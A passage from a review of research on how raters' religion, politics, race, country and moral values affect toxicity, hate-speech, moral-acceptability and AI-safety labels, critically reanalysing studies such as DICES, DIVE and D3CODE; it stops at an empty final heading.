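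The researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as a toxic label, and estimated how each trait changed the odds of that label while holding the other traits constant. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so someone who calls 20% of comments toxic has odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.84 raises those odds to 0.46, which means calling 32% of comments toxic. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for other traits, starting from an illustrative 20% in the comparison group.

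| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| Religion somewhat important | Religion not important | 1.57 | 28% |
| Religion not too important | Religion not important | 1.22 | 23% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of similar comments | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 | 25% |
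| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |

Religion had the largest effect, which grew with each step in how important religion was to the rater. This steady rise is more convincing than a single gap between two groups. If the pattern holds for other comments, a pool with too few religious people will call fewer comments toxic than the population would, no matter how well its raters agree.

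When describing toxic comments, people to whom religion was very important had 1.60 times the odds of calling one profane, 1.31 times the odds of calling one an identity attack, and 1.88 times the odds of calling one a threat. The larger effect for profanity than for identity attacks fits an obvious explanation, but it is less clear why religion would have that effect on threats.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ raters may recognise attacks that others miss, because they are harassed more often. The separate result for people who had been targets fits that idea. People who had only seen toxic comments before had lower odds of calling a new one toxic (0.78), perhaps because they had grown used to them.

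### Why party hardly mattered to Kumar's raters

Raters' politics explained a good deal about their ratings in Sap and colleagues' first study but nearly nothing here. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different comments, asked different questions and controlled for different variables.

Sap and colleagues analysed each type of post separately, and two of their three types concerned race or dialect, whereas Kumar and colleagues' main odds ratio averages over all types of comments. If conservatives are more lenient about some comments and stricter about others, or if each side objects to insults against its own politicians, that average can be near 1 even though the two sides often disagree. The comments included some likely to divide them, such as sneers at liberals who drive a Prius and abuse of the Republican Party.

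Asking raters how racist a post is invites political disagreement that asking about toxicity may not, because Americans disagree along party lines about what counts as racism. In Sap and colleagues' first study, conservatism correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of anti-Black posts than with their offensiveness ratings.

The studies also differ in their controls. Kumar and colleagues held constant religion, parenthood, education and opinions about who should deal with toxic comments. American conservatives are more religious than liberals on average. If religious conservatives flag more comments because they are religious, this appears in the model as an effect of religion, and little effect of party remains. Sap and colleagues tested each trait on its own and did not include religion. In their data, conservatism and racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70, so much of the apparent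 effect of party could come from beliefs about race.

The mix of comments is probably the most important of these differences, because political effects change direction even within Sap and colleagues' data. Kumar and colleagues have released their dataset, so researchers could test this by estimating the effect of party separately for racist comments, swearing and attacks on each side's politicians. The odds ratio of 1.02 is good evidence that conservatives and liberals were about equally strict overall, but they may still have objected to different comments.

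### Race, age and education

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a dataset whose raters came from Prolific and matched the American population on sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, with about nine ratings per comment. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most there. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29.

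In a model that controlled for age, gender and education, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than white raters did. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Scores did not differ significantly by gender or education. The model did not include politics or religion.

These gaps are modest on a five-point scale, and less certain than the published significance levels imply. Each person rated 50 comments, but the model accounted only for differences between comments, so it treated 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. A sample of 262 that matches the population has only about 35 Black raters, so a few unusually strict raters could shift their average.

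Some of the racial gap might also come from how people use a scale. In another part of POPQUORN, where a separate group rated the politeness of emails, Black raters also gave higher scores than white raters, by about 0.13 points. A stricter rater would presumably find a comment more offensive and an email less polite. Higher scores on both could mean that Black raters judge the two kinds of text by different norms, or that they are slightly more willing to give high scores.

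Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with scores that other workers had given the same comments earlier. The average scores of white raters had a correlation of 0.66 with the original scores, and those of Black and Asian raters about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original raters were probably white, but the comparison provides almost no evidence about who they were, because the averages for white raters include more ratings. A comment with nine raters from this pool would typically have about six white raters and only one Black rater, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. With an alpha of 0.29, that extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

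The effects of age and education also differ between studies. In Kumar and colleagues' data, people under 35 were more likely to call a comment toxic than those aged 35 to 44, and people over 60 were not especially strict. People with an advanced degree were also more likely to call a comment toxic in that data, but an advanced degree made no significant difference in POPQUORN. A dataset maker can't take a correction for age or education from one dataset and apply it to another.

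### Tests from 2026

Besides running their simulation, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos reanalysed four existing datasets, including those of Sap and Kumar. They looked for comments whose ratings formed separate clusters, such as many 1s and many 5s with few ratings in between. They then tested whether grouping raters by a real trait explained the clusters better than randomly assigning them to groups of the same sizes.

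Gender and race consistently explained some of the splits. Disagreement also grew with the distance between groups, so irreligious and very religious raters disagreed more than raters with more similar views of religion. This supports the step-by-step pattern in Kumar and colleagues' odds ratios, though the data partly overlap. It doesn't show whether religious people object to different comments or are stricter overall, since either could produce two clusters.

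Kumar and colleagues found that women and men called nearly the same share of comments toxic, with an odds ratio of 0.95. If gender still explains disagreements about individual comments, men and women may be equally strict but object to different things.

In the Sap and Kumar datasets, some comments stayed polarised within every possible group of three or more of their raters, so no division of the raters matched the disagreement. This could mean that much moral disagreement is unrelated to group membership, but it could also be chance, since each comment had only five or six ratings. On this measure, three people who answer 1, 1 and 3 count as partly polarised because nobody chose 2. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliable results need up to 20 raters per comment, several times what most datasets have.

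Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, asked 34 American MTurk workers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election for hate speech, conspiracy, satire and other categories. They report that the workers' ideology and party affiliation shaped the labels. Their definition of hate speech included false statements that damage someone's reputation, which leaves a lot of room for partisan judgment in an election. The study has thousands of labels but only 34 people, so each political group is small. Differences between these particular conservatives and liberals are weak evidence about conservatives and liberals in general.

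### What self-reports and correlations leave open

Researchers can't randomly assign party or religion the way an earlier experiment randomly alerted some raters to a tweet's dialect, so all of the results above compare people who differ in many ways at once. Religious raters may be stricter because of their beliefs, where they live, or something else that nobody asked about. Adding controls helps only with the traits that a survey measured.

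Another difficulty is that Sap and colleagues asked about beliefs after the ratings, and someone who has just scored five racist posts may answer a question about discrimination differently. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the comments could have influenced workers' answers about whether they had ever been targets. Raters may also hide views that they expect others to condemn. Few people in the first Sap study admitted to strongly racist beliefs, so the correlations are weak evidence about those who hold such beliefs most firmly.

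Careless answers could also produce some of the associations. A worker who rushes through a survey by choosing the top option would report that religion is very important and that most comments are extremely toxic. Enough workers like this would create a link between religion and toxicity ratings where none exists. Kumar and colleagues removed people who failed an attention question or gave a poor written answer, which should have limited the problem but may not have eliminated it.

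Group differences are averages, and people within a group vary a good deal. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting Perspective to a demographic group improved its accuracy far less than adjusting it to an individual. Devout raters are somewhat more likely to give high toxicity ratings, but knowing that a rater is devout is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular comment.

"Religious" is a broad category. Kumar and colleagues asked raters how important religion was to them but not which religion they followed, so devout Baptists and devout Muslims are grouped together, though they might well disagree about a joke at the expense of Islam. Datasets often include too few raters from minority religions to test this. In the data behind *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), Muslims made up 38% of the religious targets but only 0.7% of the raters (56 people).

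## How country and moral outlook shift judgments of offence and acceptability

Most of the evidence on raters' politics, race and religion comes from Americans, so it reveals little about differences between countries. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people from 21 countries rate English comments for offensiveness and then answer a questionnaire about their moral values. The resulting dataset, described in *D3CODE* (2024), can be used to compare countries and test whether moral values explain the differences between them.

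### Offence in eight regions

The 4,554 comments came from two toxicity datasets released by Jigsaw. Half had middling toxicity scores, which suggested that people would disagree about them. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed a moral sentiment. Each person rated 35 comments on a five-point scale starting at 0, "not offensive at all". At least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment.

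Raters from the Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19, followed by Latin Americans with 1.13. Raters from Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) gave the lowest, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The largest gap, 0.39 points, is small compared with the variation within each region, where the standard deviation was between about 1.2 and 1.5. Individual countries differed more than regions did. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6.

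Half the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language and half relied on their own understanding. The definition reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

Raters in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower scores. This trend was not significant across all 21 countries (p = 0.18) but was significant when Davani and colleagues excluded China (p = 0.005). Because excluding one country changes the result, 21 countries are too few to support firm claims about which features of a culture make people stricter.

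The rules for screening raters may also have affected the averages. The researchers included five test sentences that they considered completely inoffensive, and rejected anyone who disagreed about even one. The test sentences included "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on", which a careful reader could find slightly dismissive. The researchers also removed people who gave similar answers throughout. This could exclude people who honestly found none of the comments offensive, who are presumably most common in the most lenient countries.

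All the raters said they read and wrote English well. Fluent English speakers in Cairo or São Paulo may know American norms better than their neighbours, in which case the study understates the differences between countries. Misunderstood slang could instead have exaggerated them. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2 to 4% elsewhere. Native speakers are unlikely to have understood less, so raters in other regions may have been more inclined to guess than to say they didn't understand.

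### How much of the variation belongs to countries

Davani and colleagues also found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The rest comes from the comments themselves and from raters' reactions to particular comments, including inconsistency in their ratings.

These three figures measure only overall strictness, because the model, as the researchers describe it, gives each rater, country and region a single level of strictness. If Brazilians were stricter than Germans about one kind of comment and more lenient about another, the model would include that difference in the remainder.

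Country's share of 2.9% makes it a poor guide to how one person will rate a comment, but it can still greatly affect a whole pool's average. If a dataset maker recruits everyone from one country, strict and lenient individuals partly cancel out, so their contribution to the variance of the pool's average falls to 39.5 divided by the number of raters. The contribution of country and region together stays at 3.6 because all the raters share it. The two contributions are about equal with 11 raters, and the shared one is about nine times as large with 100. If the labels are meant to represent people everywhere, adding more raters from the same country will not correct for that country's strictness or leniency.

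Some comments divided the regions in ways that strictness can't explain. The table shows three of those that *D3CODE* lists as the most disputed.

| Subject of the comment | Majority found it offensive | Majority did not |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender athletes and students | Arab countries, Latin America, North America, Oceania | India and Singapore, Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
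| Whether public support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law | Arab countries, India and Singapore, Latin America, North America | Oceania, Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
| Christian supporters of Donald Trump | India and Singapore, Latin America, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa | Arab countries, North America, Sinosphere, Western Europe |

Most raters from Oceania, one of the two most lenient regions overall, objected to the first and third comments, while most raters from the Arab countries, the strictest region, accepted the third. These are extreme cases from a list of thousands, and a regional majority may be only two people out of three, so the averages for each type of comment are more reliable. Regional majorities differed most over comments that mentioned a social group (average standard deviation 0.47), compared with borderline comments (0.41) and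 those with moral sentiment (0.31).

### From region to moral concern to rating

The questionnaire had 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", which measures care. It gave each rater a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six moral foundations. Davani and colleagues used these scores in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They proceeded in three steps:

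1. They checked that offensiveness ratings differed by region.
2. They checked that moral concerns differed by region, which was true of all six.
3. They predicted ratings from region and one moral concern together, to see how much of the regional difference ran through that concern.

Suppose raters in one region rate comments 0.30 points higher than raters in another and score half a point higher on care. If, within each region, each additional point on care goes with ratings 0.14 points higher, then care accounts for 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 points of the gap, and the other 0.23 points come from something else.

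In the real data, only care and purity accounted for a significant part of the regional difference, with estimated effects of −0.034 and −0.007. Davani and colleagues give one figure per concern for all eight regions, so the signs are hard to interpret, but both figures are small compared with the gap of 0.39 between the strictest and most lenient regions. The pattern also varied by region. People who placed more weight on care gave clearly higher ratings in the Arab countries but lower ones in the Sinosphere, which the researchers attribute to the unusual Chinese data.

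The results fit the idea that moral concerns differ by region and affect people's ratings. But the study has the same weaknesses as the American surveys, since it did not assign moral outlooks at random and raters answered the questionnaire after reading dozens of comments, many of them rude. Being religious could raise both concern for purity and ratings of offence. A habit of choosing the high end of any scale could also link the two if it is more common in some regions, though that habit should have produced an effect for all six concerns.

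Mediation analysis of a single survey can therefore show that care and purity are plausible links, since finding them unrelated to the ratings would have counted against them. But it can't show that a rater pool that differed only in its moral concerns would give different labels.

### Individual values against national ones

Davani and colleagues then split each person's care score into their country's average and their distance from it. People one point above their national average gave ratings 0.14 points higher, which was highly significant. A one-point difference between national averages was associated with a 0.27-point difference in ratings, which was not significant (p = 0.087). For purity, both figures were 0.05, and again only the individual effect was significant.

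They conclude that individual moral concerns matter more than national ones. For care, however, the national estimate is almost twice the individual one. The national estimate is less certain because it is based on only 21 national averages, while the individual estimate is based on thousands of people. A non-significant result from so few countries doesn't show that national values have little effect.

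They also conclude that moral values matter far more than geography and culture in judgments of offence, a claim Xu and Jurgens repeat in their survey. The variance shares do not support so strong a claim, because the 39.5% covers every lasting difference between individuals, including mood, temperament and how they use a scale. If care scores have a standard deviation of a full point, which is generous when most people score high, an effect of 0.14 per point would explain roughly 1% of the variation in ratings, less than country does. Other values would add something, and a better questionnaire might find a stronger link. But the study mainly shows that individuals differ a lot, and most of the reasons remain unknown.

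### Moral profiles that cross borders

*D3CODE* used k-means, which groups people with similar scores, to sort raters into six clusters by their six moral scores. Members of one cluster agreed strongly with all kinds of moral statement, and most came from India and Singapore, Sub-Saharan Africa or the Arab countries. Members of the smallest cluster agreed least with most kinds of statement, and came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. The other four clusters had more mixed profiles.

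Region and moral outlook therefore overlap only partly. Recruiting raters in eight regions instead of one will probably bring in a wider range of moral outlooks, but the raters could still hold similar values. Raters with similar moral profiles can also still give different ratings. The most cohesive group in the dataset was a moral cluster, but regions were more consistently distinctive than clusters.

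People in the two extreme clusters also differed in how readily they agreed with moral statements in general. This difference could reflect moral conviction or a habit of agreeing with survey questions. If it is partly habit, recruiting people from every cluster would add variety in how raters answer surveys as well as in their values.

### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared countries where English is an official or main language, which should reduce the problem of fluency. Raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the 1,580 posts in its dataset, CREHate, as hate or not hate. Of these, 980 came from an existing dataset that draws mainly on North American sources, and 600 came from the four countries outside North America.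 Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Two panels of five will sometimes disagree even if nationality makes no difference. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five, regardless of country, from the 25 people who had labelled each post. The two groups' majority labels matched on 81% of posts, so dividing raters by nationality lowered agreement by only about two percentage points on average. They describe this gap as about 2.6 standard deviations, which measures how unlikely it is to arise by chance rather than how large it is. Agreement between Singapore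 and South Africa was seven points lower than between the random groups, while agreement between Australia and Britain was nearly three points higher.

The comparison probably understates the effect of country. The random groups mix nationalities, so any disagreement between countries lowers their agreement. Two separate panels from the same country would be a better baseline, but five raters per country are too few for two panels.

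Some of the gap between Singapore and South Africa is probably noise. Raters in these two countries agreed least among themselves, with alphas of 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.46 for Americans. When five raters agree less, a different five are more likely to produce a different majority. Singapore was also the only country whose raters came from the platform Tictag, so anything unusual about Tictag's workers would look like a trait of Singaporeans.

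Raters from different countries agreed less when their cultures were further apart on an established index, with a correlation of −0.66. The correlation is based on only five countries, which form ten pairs, and Singapore is in four of those pairs.

People in different countries can also disagree because they know different things. One post was a racist joke about trees in Harlem, which makes sense only to readers who know Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood in New York. Four countries labelled it as hate, but South Africa did not, possibly because its raters missed the reference. Countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from the existing dataset but 76.2% of the newly collected ones, which more often depended on local knowledge.

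Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjective matters such as opinions on a divisive topic. They inferred the causes from the posts without asking the raters, so these figures are rough estimates. If they are about right, much of the disagreement between countries is about what a post means, and a local reader could settle some of it without anyone changing their moral outlook.

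### Whether an act is acceptable

The Social Chemistry dataset covers the moral acceptability of acts such as telling a woman what to do or questioning one's sexual orientation. Its original raters were largely white, college-educated American women. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected new judgments on 300 of the dataset's more controversial items from 612 volunteers on LabintheWild, a website for online experiments.

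Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of every item and correlated the averages with the original labels. The table gives some of their results. Its last column is a rough estimate of the correlation each group would have had, with its actual number of ratings, if its members had judged as people from English-speaking countries did. The estimate rests on the assumptions that a single rating has a reliability of 0.51, the alpha among people from English-speaking countries, and that each group's ratings fell on the items at random.

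| Volunteers | Ratings | Correlation with original labels | Expected from number of ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country lived in longest** | | | |
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Confucian (East Asian) | 528 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| **Religion** | | | |
| Christian | 1,969 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
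| Jewish | 204 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hindu | 201 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Buddhist | 189 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Muslim | 319 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Spiritual | 88 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| **Native language** | | | |
| English | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Other | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset aligns best with people from English-speaking countries. Much of the gap between 0.76 and 0.54 or 0.45 comes from differences in the number of ratings, as in Pei and Jurgens' comparison of white and Black raters. An average item had about 28 ratings from English-speaking countries and only one from African-Islamic countries.

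Correlations for the African-Islamic and Latin American groups are still below what noise alone would predict, especially for the Latin American group. But a typical volunteer judged about 18 items, so each group probably had only 15 to 17 people. When Santy and colleagues instead grouped people by where they lived at the time, the Latin American correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.54. The Baltic and East Asian correlations were higher than expected, which is another sign of how much results from such small samples can vary. The researchers warn that results from small groups may not generalise.

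The number of ratings is enough to explain the differences between religious groups. Christians had the highest correlation and by far the most ratings, and every religious group's correlation matched or exceeded the estimate. But a correlation over 300 varied items can be high even when groups clearly disagree about a few of them. Christians rated "going to church to practice your religion" as good (1.33 on average), while people without a religion rated it as okay (0.05).

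Native language provides the best evidence of a real difference. Non-native speakers supplied more than 2,000 ratings, about seven per item. Their correlation was 0.62, whereas noise alone would have left it near 0.73. These raters came from many countries, so the figure can't show whose norms differed, and some may also have misread the English.

### Raters' own values in moral datasets

People who build datasets of moral labels could record their raters' values and check whether those who care about purity find more of it. Ren and colleagues' analysis of tweets allows only an indirect check, because their models received an identifying number for each rater but no information about the rater's beliefs. They compared two ways of adding the rater's identity. A simple model learned only how readily each rater used each label, which resembles strictness. A fuller model also learned how each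 rater responded to different content.

The simple model achieved 4.2 points of the fuller model's 10.2-point gain in average F1 score. For purity, the F1 scores were 56.3 without the rater's identity, 62.7 with the simple model and 72.9 with the fuller one. Strictness thus accounts for less than half of the improvement. The rest seems to come from raters responding differently to particular tweets, though differences in topic may again explain part of it.

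*Just a strange pic* (2025) examined moral language in the comments of people who rated the safety of AI-generated images. Comments that expressed care, equality or purity went with higher ratings of harm, and those that expressed care or purity also went with slightly lower agreement between raters. Care and purity are the two concerns that Davani and colleagues found to matter. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the comments show how people justified a rating rather than what they valued beforehand, and someone who has judged an image harmful will naturally explain the judgment in terms of harm or disgust.

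*MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset of moral values in hate speech, has unusually full records of its raters, covering their politics, religion, income, personality and answers to the same moral questionnaire that Davani and colleagues used. But there were only five raters, all graduate students, with an average age of 29. If the most religious rater is also the most conservative, nobody can separate the effect of religion on the labels from that of politics, or either one from that person's individual habits.

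## How groups differ in rating the safety of AI outputs

Companies that build chatbots and image generators pay people to judge whether the outputs are safe. Safety covers more than offensiveness, because an output can also be unsafe if it helps someone cause harm, spreads a false claim or promotes a product. Google researchers led the work on two datasets with enough ratings of each item to compare groups of raters, DICES for chatbot conversations and DIVE for generated images.

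### Sixteen questions and one verdict

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering direct harm, unfair bias, misinformation, controversial political statements, and breaches of policy such as endorsing a brand or a celebrity.

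The researchers then combined each rater's answers about a conversation into one verdict. The verdict was "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question, and "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". It was "safe" only if the rater answered "no" to all 16 questions. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Under this rule, two raters can agree that a conversation is unsafe even if one objects to a racial stereotype and the other to an advertisement for a soft drink. The rule also magnifies random errors, so a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to a random 2% of questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. The dataset includes the answers to every question, so researchers can check whether raters who agreed also had the same reason.

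Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters in each of three age groups. They excluded 19 of the 123 raters as unreliable, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino raters but 17 to 21% of every other racial group. Any comparison of men and women in this dataset therefore depends partly on how the researchers decided who was unreliable, though the excluded men may just have been careless.

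The larger part of DICES has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States. Each person rated only some of the conversations, and each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings.

### A reply that divided Black and white raters

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the 350 conversations. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user came back. Of the 104 raters who remained after the exclusions, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

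The full pool was large and mixed enough to produce a majority for "unsafe", but most datasets have only three to five raters per item. Five Black raters drawn at random from this pool would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 84% of the time, and five white raters about 25% of the time. Homan and colleagues chose this example because the gap was wide, and the typical gap is much smaller.

### Race and gender in combination

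Homan and colleagues pooled both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and about 101,000 verdicts, to measure the typical gap. Their statistical models allowed raters to differ in strictness and conversations to differ in risk. The researchers then added the raters' race, gender, age and education to the models.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. Homan and colleagues estimated an 89% chance that men and women differed at all, but only a 38% chance that the difference was large. They found clearer differences when they let the effect of gender vary by race. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe. Comparing all women with all men, or all Asian raters with everyone else, would partly hide both results.

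The evidence for these combinations is thin, however. The data include only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined, so the estimate for East Asian women probably rests on about a dozen people. Letting race interact with the other traits also hardly improved the models' predictions of new ratings, raising their score (higher is better) only from −47,374 to −47,349. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler and more complex models predict about equally well.

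The published models have no term for the rater's country, and many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so a difference that appears to be about ethnicity could be about country. South Asian raters' verdicts also changed far more than white raters' did between the first round of labeling, which used the 990 conversations, and the last, which used the 350. This could be because the later conversations were more harmful or because the last round had no raters in India.

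Homan and colleagues also tested whether groups responded differently to more serious harm, which experts had graded from "benign" to "extreme". From the lowest grade to the highest, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose by 33 percentage points for Indigenous raters (from 20% to 53%) and by 11 points for white raters. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, but if this result holds, the groups differ in how much the severity of harm affects their ratings, as well as in overall strictness.

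The effect of age is unclear because Homan and colleagues report in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, and in another that younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe".

### The crowd and the company's experts

Aroyo and colleagues also had labels for the 350 conversations from in-house experts, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

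Nearly all the disagreements run in one direction, so the experts were mostly just stricter. A single "yes" was enough to make a rater's verdict "unsafe", which made unsafe labels more likely. The majority vote made them less likely, because a conversation that 45% of raters considered unsafe still counted as safe. Lowering the cut-off from a half to a third would have brought the raters' labels closer to the experts' on some conversations, but it would also have flagged more of those that the experts considered safe.

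The experts are best placed to judge safety if "unsafe" means that an output breaks the guidelines they write, but the judgment of six employees is weak evidence of what the public would find harmful.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, introduced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 text prompts, each paired with an image that a model generated from it. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair was rated by people from at least 20 of the 30 groups.

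The pool was still narrow in some ways. Raters came from Prolific in the United States and Britain, and had to have at least a technical or community college education and be willing to view harmful content. The 30 groups did not cover politics or religion. Some ethnic categories were also broader than their names suggest, since "South Asian" included Southeast Asians and "East Asian" included people from the Middle East.

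Raters answered two questions on a scale from 0 to 4, one about how harmful they found the image themselves and one about how harmful others would find it.

| | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Average score, white raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Probability that a Black rater scores higher than a white rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Average score, women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
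| Average score, men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Probability that a woman scores higher than a man | 0.55 | 0.52 |

A probability of 0.50 would mean no difference. The test behind these figures normally counts a tie as half a win for each side, and ties are common because so many raters chose "not at all harmful". If half of all comparisons were ties, 0.57 would mean the Black rater scored harm higher in 32% of comparisons and the white rater in 18%. The gap between Black and white raters was the largest between any two ethnic groups. Age made almost no difference. The probability that a rater aged 18 to 27 scored harm higher than one aged 44 or over was 0.503.

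The gaps are narrower for "harm to others" mainly because the more lenient groups raised their scores more. White raters' average rose by 0.38 points and Black raters' by 0.15. Many white raters apparently expected others to object to images that did not bother them personally. Asking raters only about harm to others would produce smaller group differences, but the ratings would partly be guesses about other people.

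To see how often these differences would change a label, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They then counted the images that one panel would usually flag and the other would not. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that other panels passed, or about 6%. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images in each category that panels of men passed. For most images, the choice of group would not reliably change the label.

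The choice of images may have widened some of these gaps, since people may be more sensitive to images of their own group. The prompts mention women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys, and Black people more often than other ethnic groups. Only some combinations of demographic groups, most clearly Black raters under 44, agreed noticeably more with one another than with everyone else.

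### Images chosen for disagreement

Agreement across all of DIVE's raters was low, with an alpha of 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues chose images that would divide people. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Each image already had six verdicts, one from the contestant who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained in safety policy. For each topic, the researchers first picked the images with the most evenly split verdicts.

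In the contest data, all six people had called about 44% of the images unsafe. In DIVE, the share is 5.5%. Removing clear cases lowers alpha because people would agree about them most easily. The figure of 0.24 therefore measures agreement on hard cases, not on an image generator's ordinary output. Group differences might also be smaller for ordinary output, since people's backgrounds matter less when an image is obviously harmless or horrific.

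The selection also affects the comparison with the policy-trained raters. Only 24% of the DIVE images had been rated unsafe by a majority of those raters. Rastogi and colleagues compared these verdicts with the most common score among the 637 new raters and found that the policy-trained raters had missed many images in the "bias" category, but fewer sexual or violent ones. Two automated safety classifiers also missed many of the biased images. The researchers conclude that existing evaluations may miss harms that diverse raters are better at catching.

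That may be right, but the comparison was biased against the policy-trained raters. Among equally split images, the researchers had favoured those that most policy-trained raters called safe, and all five had called the image safe in 366 of the 1,000 pairs. Any new group of raters would probably have objected to some of them. The comparison also used the higher of each new rater's two scores, so an image could count as harmful because raters thought others would mind it.

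Rastogi and colleagues did not collect the policy-trained raters' demographics, so, as they acknowledge, they can't tell whether those raters judged differently because of their training or their backgrounds. A diverse group of raters with the same training might have missed the same images.

### Politics and religion

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot, not its replies, from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects people most often use to harm themselves. The study also asked raters about their politics and religion, which neither DICES nor DIVE used to group raters. Liberals, men and more educated people gave lower ratings, while people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ones.

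Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues call the effect of traits small but systematic, which may overstate it. With only 100 raters, ten traits unrelated to harm would by chance explain about a tenth of the differences in people's average ratings. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation, chance alone would explain about 2% of it.

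The importance of religion to the rater had no separate effect in Li and colleagues' study, but it was the strongest predictor in Kumar and colleagues' study of toxic comments. These results need not conflict, because Li and colleagues' method drops traits that add little to the others, and their model already included politics and a measure of traditional values, both of which overlap with religion. The raters also judged different material, and devout raters may object more to swearing without being stricter about a question on crime or self-harm.

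Individual differences were easier to detect than group differences. Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 predict a person's ratings of 50 requests. Its average error was about 20 points when they gave it that person's ratings of 100 other requests, and about 25 points when they gave it the pool's average ratings instead.

### American and German raters

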